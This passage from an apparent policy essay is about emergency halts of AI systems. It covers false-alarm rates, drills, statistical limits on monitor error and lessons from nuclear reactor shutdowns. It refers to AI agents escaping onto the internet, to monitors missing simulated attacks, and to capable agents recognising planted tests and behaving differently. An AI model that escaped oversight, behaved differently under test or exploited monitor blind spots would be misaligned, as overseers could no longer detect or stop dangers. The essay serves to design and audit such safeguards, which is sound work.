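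A stricter threshold can shorten warning time, as American tornado forecasters have found. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that as the National Weather Service concentrated on cutting false alarms, its average warning time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so that trading warning time for fewer false alarms would not reduce casualties.

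### Whether halts get easier with practice

Some supporters of pausing AI think false halts could make later ones easier. The first halt is the hardest, because nobody has the tools or knows whom to call, and many people doubt it can be done. Each halt leaves behind procedures and staff who have used them. OpenAI discovered on 20 September that its automatic shutdown didn't work, which was better than discovering it during a catastrophe. Customers who have switched to an older model once will also find it less alarming the second time.

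Lim and colleagues' surveys offer some support for the idea that false alarms can be useful practice, since about half their respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to prepare for the next tornado. But people often intend to prepare and then don't. Practice can also strengthen opposition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments learned how to impose restrictions, but opponents also learned how to organise against them. China's stock-market circuit breaker was triggered repeatedly, yet it lasted only four days. Practice probably helps most if people agree afterwards that the halt was reasonable, which is most likely when the halt is short and has a fallback.

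The opposite view is that early alarms about AI use up people's attention before the real danger arrives. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. On this account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. By the time the technology improves and the concern becomes valid, society has learned to ignore it.

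The Lemoine effect is inferred from a few examples and is too strong as a rule about all alarms. Despite years of premature warnings about AI agents escaping human control, the Hugging Face breach led to new monitoring at OpenAI and a bill in Congress within weeks. The supplement itself concludes that governments should act on ordinary warnings now instead of waiting for an unmistakable one. That would mean a low threshold, and so more of the false alarms that are supposed to be harmful under the Lemoine effect.

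Officials may be able to limit some of the damage from false alarms by stating the probability of disaster in a halt order. Such an order would be easier to defend after a false halt than one that announced a danger as fact. Critics often count a call for precautions as a failed prediction of disaster, but anyone who requests or orders a halt because of a 5 per cent risk expects no disaster 19 times out of 20. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, showing people the chance of a freeze alongside the advice raised compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Officials may fear that a developer will read "5 per cent" as permission to carry on, so they should also explain in the order why a 5 per cent risk justifies a halt.

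## Testing the halt and reviewing it after a false alarm

Most halts will probably be false alarms, so a designer has to prepare for those as well as for real dangers. That means rehearsing the halt and forecasting its errors beforehand, then retracting and reviewing each mistaken halt. US nuclear power has decades of relevant records, because reactors shut down automatically when a measurement, such as water level, passes a set limit. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

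### Rehearsing the whole chain

A halt works only if the monitor detects the danger, somebody acts on the alert and the switch stops the activity. If those steps succeed 93, 90 and 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the halt works about 80 per cent of the time. Testing only the monitor would miss failures in the other two steps. On 20 September 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitor and staff responded within 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

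The same thing happened at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, the sensors correctly signalled for a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have carried it out stayed closed, and operators stopped the reactor by hand. Investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) arrived the next day. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) describes how their questions led the plant's owner to re-read a computer printout, which showed that both breakers had also failed on 22 February. Nobody had noticed the earlier failure. Operators had stopped the reactor by hand that time too, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* (an ATWS is a disturbance in which the automatic shutdown fails).

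A breaker on the plant's second reactor had failed a test in August 1982, and one had failed during a real shutdown in January 1983. Yet both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before the first double failure, so one successful test is weak evidence that a switch will work next time. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

A good drill for an AI halt would start with a planted alert and end with the real switch stopping a real but unimportant job. The staff on duty shouldn't know the alert is a test, but somebody else should know and watch for a genuine alert arriving at the same time. Some drills should happen at night or without the usual decision-maker. Staff should also practise lifting the halt.

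If a company plants one alert a month and a real danger arises once in 19 years, staff will see about 230 planted alerts for each real danger. With drills this frequent, they may start to assume that every alert is a test. The company can reduce this risk by telling staff that an alert was planted only after they have completed the halt.

### Exercises and plans for AI emergencies

Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Some organisations have started to practise. In RAND's exercise, participants played senior officials facing rogue AI agents. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that OpenAI says its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also been planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe,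 but Curi reports that this planning is mainly about educating members of Congress.

Talking through a scenario can reveal that two people each expect the other to order the halt. Companies also need live drills to find out whether the switch works.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how several organisations would respond to one together. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, which would be updated partly on the basis of drills and real incidents.

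Such a registry could expose conflicts between plans before an emergency. For instance, a cloud provider might plan to cut off a developer's whole cluster after an escape, while the developer plans to use that cluster to trace the escaped agents. The authority could keep the plans confidential, since they would be useful to attackers.

Mengesha also suggests that companies could put up money and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. That would discourage empty promises, but it could also distort the triggers. A company that loses money for failing to halt but not for halting needlessly will halt too readily or choose a trigger so extreme that it is unlikely to be met. The panel would therefore have to judge the triggers as well as whether companies acted on them.

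A Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes their four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for signs of one, responding, and recovering. The guidelines also set four levels of severity and ask providers to assess their own responses afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped, and recommend that regulators require developers to commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities.

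### Estimating errors when real dangers are rare

A company can measure its hit rate by planting test cases, such as a scripted agent that uses a stolen password, and counting how many set off the halt. It can't rely on real dangers for this, because it may see only one or two in a generation. If the monitor catches 93 of 100 varied cases, the true hit rate on cases like these is probably between about 86 and 97 per cent.

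The test cases have to differ from one another. In the tests of the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, each of 40 simulated attacks ran ten times, but the monitoring missed most of them either every time or never, so the 400 trials gave the company little more information than 40 would have.

Planted cases also resemble dangers that somebody has already imagined, and a capable agent might recognise a test and behave differently. The measured hit rate is therefore likely to be higher than the real rate for a new kind of danger. Asking outsiders to invent some of the cases would help, as would using attacks that other companies have suffered.

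For the false-alarm rate, the company can use its records of safe periods. Suppose it has gone 52 weeks without a false halt. If the weekly false-alarm rate is p, and the weeks are independent, the chance of such a year is (1 − p)^52. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of a year like this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/52) = 5.6 per cent

At 95 per cent confidence, the company can rule out only false-halt rates above about 6 per cent a week, or about three a year. The rule of three estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of periods without an error. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule also applies to planted cases if the monitor misses none of them.

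| Record without an error | Highest error rate consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 52 weeks without a false halt | 5.6% a week, or about three a year |
| 156 weeks without a false halt | 1.9% a week, or about one a year |
| 60 planted cases, none missed | 5% of such cases |
| 300 planted cases, none missed | 1% of such cases |

Counting days instead of weeks doesn't help, because 365 quiet days are also consistent with about three false halts a year. The company needs more years of records or more systems to watch. It could run a new monitor on saved logs from several clusters, without letting the monitor stop anything, and collect several years' worth of evidence in a few days. This works less well if the clusters share the causes of their false alarms.

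Some weeks without an alarm will have been dangerous. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days in July before the alert of 19 July. A few unnoticed dangers among hundreds of safe weeks barely change the false-alarm rate, but leaving them out of the count can make the hit rate look far too high. Auditors should therefore examine a random sample of periods without an alarm as well as every halt.

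When a warning remains in dispute, the company can report the number of false halts as a range. If two halts were clearly false and two are disputed, the range is two to four.

### Publishing how many false halts to expect

Once it has these estimates, the company or government can publish the number of false halts it expects each year. The first one will then surprise people less, and outsiders can check whether the system works as its designers said it would.

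*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) explains how analysts set such limits for reactor shutdowns. They choose a past period in which the rate was stable, then calculate a number that the next year's count has a 95 per cent chance of staying at or below. For the earlier weekly design with 3.5 expected false halts a year, that number is seven, so eight or more in a year should prompt a review.

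The limit is slow to reveal a change. If the true rate of false halts doubled to seven a year, the chance of exceeding the limit in the first year would be only about 40 per cent. A year with no false halts should also prompt questions, since the chance of that is only about 3 per cent if the design is working as expected. Somebody may have raised the threshold, or the monitor may have stopped reading some of the logs.

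Going over the limit should start an investigation, but it shouldn't stop anyone from ordering another halt, because a run of false alarms doesn't make the next warning false. The NRC used to set limits like this for yearly counts of reactor events, and its staff assessed possible safety problems whenever a count went over. In 2016 the staff proposed ending the programme, noting that it had never led to regulatory action.

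### During and after a false halt

The record should begin with the first alert and show who saw it, what evidence they had, what they decided and when each step finished. It should include alerts that staff dismissed and near misses, such as a danger that somebody found by chance before the monitor detected it. Somebody also has to read the records. At Salem, the evidence of the first failure went unnoticed on paper for four days, and the plant had a second failure in that time.

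Once responders know there is no danger, they should retract the warning immediately, even if they don't yet know what triggered it. To avoid a delay like Hawaii's, the company should write a cancellation message in advance and have somebody on duty who can send it. The message should claim only what responders know, such as "We found no danger and are still looking for the cause," because a confident explanation that turns out to be wrong is harder to defend.

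A company can retract a warning and restart the work at different times. After Salem, the NRC told operators in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) to make sure they fully understood the cause of any unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting. That rule makes sense for a halted test run, but for a public service it could turn an hour-long false alarm into a week-long outage. The company might instead restart the service once it has ruled out the danger and finish the investigation afterwards.

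The company should then publish what the monitor detected, how likely the danger seemed and what the check found. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, a public database of shutdowns since 2011 with links to the individual reports, is a useful model. The NRC has also published each plant's performance in emergency drills alongside its unplanned shutdowns, as in its *3Q/2008 ROP Performance Indicators Summary*. An AI company may need to withhold some details, such as how an agent escaped, until it has fixed the weakness, but an outside reviewer should see the full account in the meantime.

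A government that wrongly halts a company might also owe it money. Compensation would give developers less reason to hide warnings. But officials might hesitate to order a halt if they expected to pay for it, and a developer could profit from its own poor monitoring. One compromise is to pay from a central fund, and only if the developer reported promptly and kept complete logs. Customers may have a stronger claim than the developer, since they had no part in the problem. For very short halts, processing the claims would probably cost more than the losses.

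After a false halt, the people who lost work will want a higher threshold, and the person who ordered the halt will want to defend the current one, so an independent body should decide whether to change the threshold. California may soon have suitable organisations, because the state has ordered an agency to publish criteria for independent verifiers of AI systems by 1 May 2027. The state has also asked for advice on placing these verifiers inside the largest developers' labs for regular audits.

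### How US reactors came to shut down less often

*1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984) counted 499 unplanned shutdowns at 77 US reactors in 1983, 87 per cent of them automatic. One reactor had 21 of the shutdowns. The table compares 1983 with later years.

| Year | Unplanned shutdowns | Automatic shutdowns per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 499, automatic and manual | 5.6 |
| 1985 | Over 500 | not given |
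| Fiscal 1999 | not given | 0.64 |
| Fiscal 2007 | About 50, automatic only | 0.48 |
| Fiscal 2008 | not given | 0.29 |
| 2022 | 41, automatic and manual | not given |

The totals for 1985 and 2007 come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the rates for 1999 to 2008 from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, and the 2022 figure from Johnson and Ma. The definitions vary a little. The rate of automatic shutdowns fell by more than 90 per cent from 1983 to 2008, even if you leave out the low-power shutdowns in 1983.

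By Eisenhut's breakdown, only about a fifth of the early shutdowns were false alarms in the ordinary sense, caused by spurious signals. In most of the others, a measurement really had passed its limit, usually because equipment had failed or somebody had made a mistake. Operators could therefore prevent many shutdowns by fixing the original problem, without making the automatic system less sensitive.

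In 1985 an industry council committed every US nuclear utility to reducing unplanned shutdowns, according to *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*. Owners of similar reactors met to share the causes of their shutdowns and the remedies. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* identifies the pumps and pipes that supply water, and the turbines and generators, as the most frequent sources of trouble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had put at least two inspectors at each plant, required immediate notice of serious events and published more information about each plant's performance.

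*Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes how engineers calculated heat and water flow to find which shutdown limits a plant could loosen or remove without violating its safety limits. The changes made the system less sensitive, but the engineers did the analysis first. An AI company could similarly test a proposed threshold by replaying past dangers and planted cases against it before adopting it.

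Fewer shutdowns don't appear to have led to more accidents. The NRC's fact sheet reports that serious safety events fell from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, and the NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) says the average has stayed near zero for more than 25 years. These figures don't directly measure how many necessary shutdowns failed to happen, but they are hard to reconcile with a large loss of protection.

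AI companies will probably find such an improvement harder. The nuclear industry had hundreds of shutdowns a year to learn from, while an AI company might have three or four halts. Reactors also get more reliable with experience. Those in commercial operation for less than two years averaged 14.5 shutdowns in 1983, more than twice the overall average. A reactor then runs for decades, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so AI companies could always be dealing with the problems of new systems. Sharing records between companies would help with both difficulties.

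### The danger of overcorrecting

As shutdowns became less common, some people in the nuclear industry worried that the pressure to avoid them had gone too far. Taylor (1989), in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, relayed a complaint from Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body. Pate warned that an operator who saw every shutdown as a black mark might hesitate to order a necessary one. Technicians might also adjust instruments to less cautious settings.

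Pate reported that 37 of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants mentioned their automatic shutdowns. Since early 1988, operators had been slow to shut down a reactor by hand in several events, though he admitted he couldn't directly blame the NRC's pressure for the delays. The NRC's staff generally rejected the charge that they were misusing the figures, but planned to clarify their guidance. Pate's organisation had an interest in less pressure from regulators, but the mechanism he described is plausible, and it would apply to an AI engineer whose manager complains after every pause.

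His organisation declined to publish counts of manual shutdowns, so that operators wouldn't worry about adding to the total. For AI, it seems better to publish all halts but not to rank engineers or teams by how many halts they order.

Raising the threshold after one embarrassing false halt would be a similar mistake. The company with the weekly monitor expects 3.5 false halts a year, so it has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one in a given year. If it reacts to the first by raising the threshold until it expects only 0.6 a year, the hit rate falls from 93 to 77 per cent, and the monitor misses more than three times as many dangers.

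The company would see the benefit within a year. The harm would be much harder to see, because with one real danger every 19 years, the change would cause one extra missed danger about every 115 years on average. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false halt, the change would still do about three times as much harm as it prevents. A company that learns only from its own experience will therefore tend to raise its threshold too far.

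A false halt can still give good reason to change the threshold. It might show that a halt does ten times as much harm as the designers assumed, or that the monitor misreads a common kind of work. If the monitor is at fault, fixing it is usually better than changing the threshold. The independent body could also wait a month before approving a higher threshold, by which time people will be calmer and the investigation may have finished.

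### Signs that a halt is failing

A halt can gradually stop working while its official rules stay the same. The table gives some warning signs, along with innocent explanations that an auditor should consider.

| Sign | What the records show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff mute or routinely override alerts | They close most alerts within seconds, often with the same note | A known bug is producing identical alerts |
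| Somebody quietly raises the threshold | Halts drop soon after a complaint, and the settings history shows a change without a reason | Engineers fixed a cause of false alarms |
| Retractions come late | The gap between clearing an alert and lifting the halt grows | Responders have added a useful second check |
| Staff report less | Auditors find as many problems as before, but staff had reported fewer of them | Monitors now find problems before staff do |
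| Work moves out of reach | Computing on monitored clusters falls, but spending on chips and cloud services doesn't | The company has moved from training to serving customers |

Planted cases can help an auditor tell a real improvement from a quietly raised threshold. The monitor should still catch as many planted cases as before if engineers have removed a cause of false alarms, but it will catch fewer if somebody has raised the threshold.

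A fall in staff reports is harder to interpret, and looks like good news. Pate's letter describes a nuclear plant where the NRC had pressed managers to reduce a repair backlog. Staff became reluctant to report defects, and an exceptionally large share of the defects that visiting inspectors found were missing from the repair system. An AI company can also compare its auditors' findings with staff reports. If staff had already reported 15 of the 20 problems auditors found one year, but only five of 20 the next, people have probably stopped speaking up.

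Zhang and colleagues note that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company could use the same principle to protect its own staff, including an engineer who orders a halt in good faith and turns out to be wrong.
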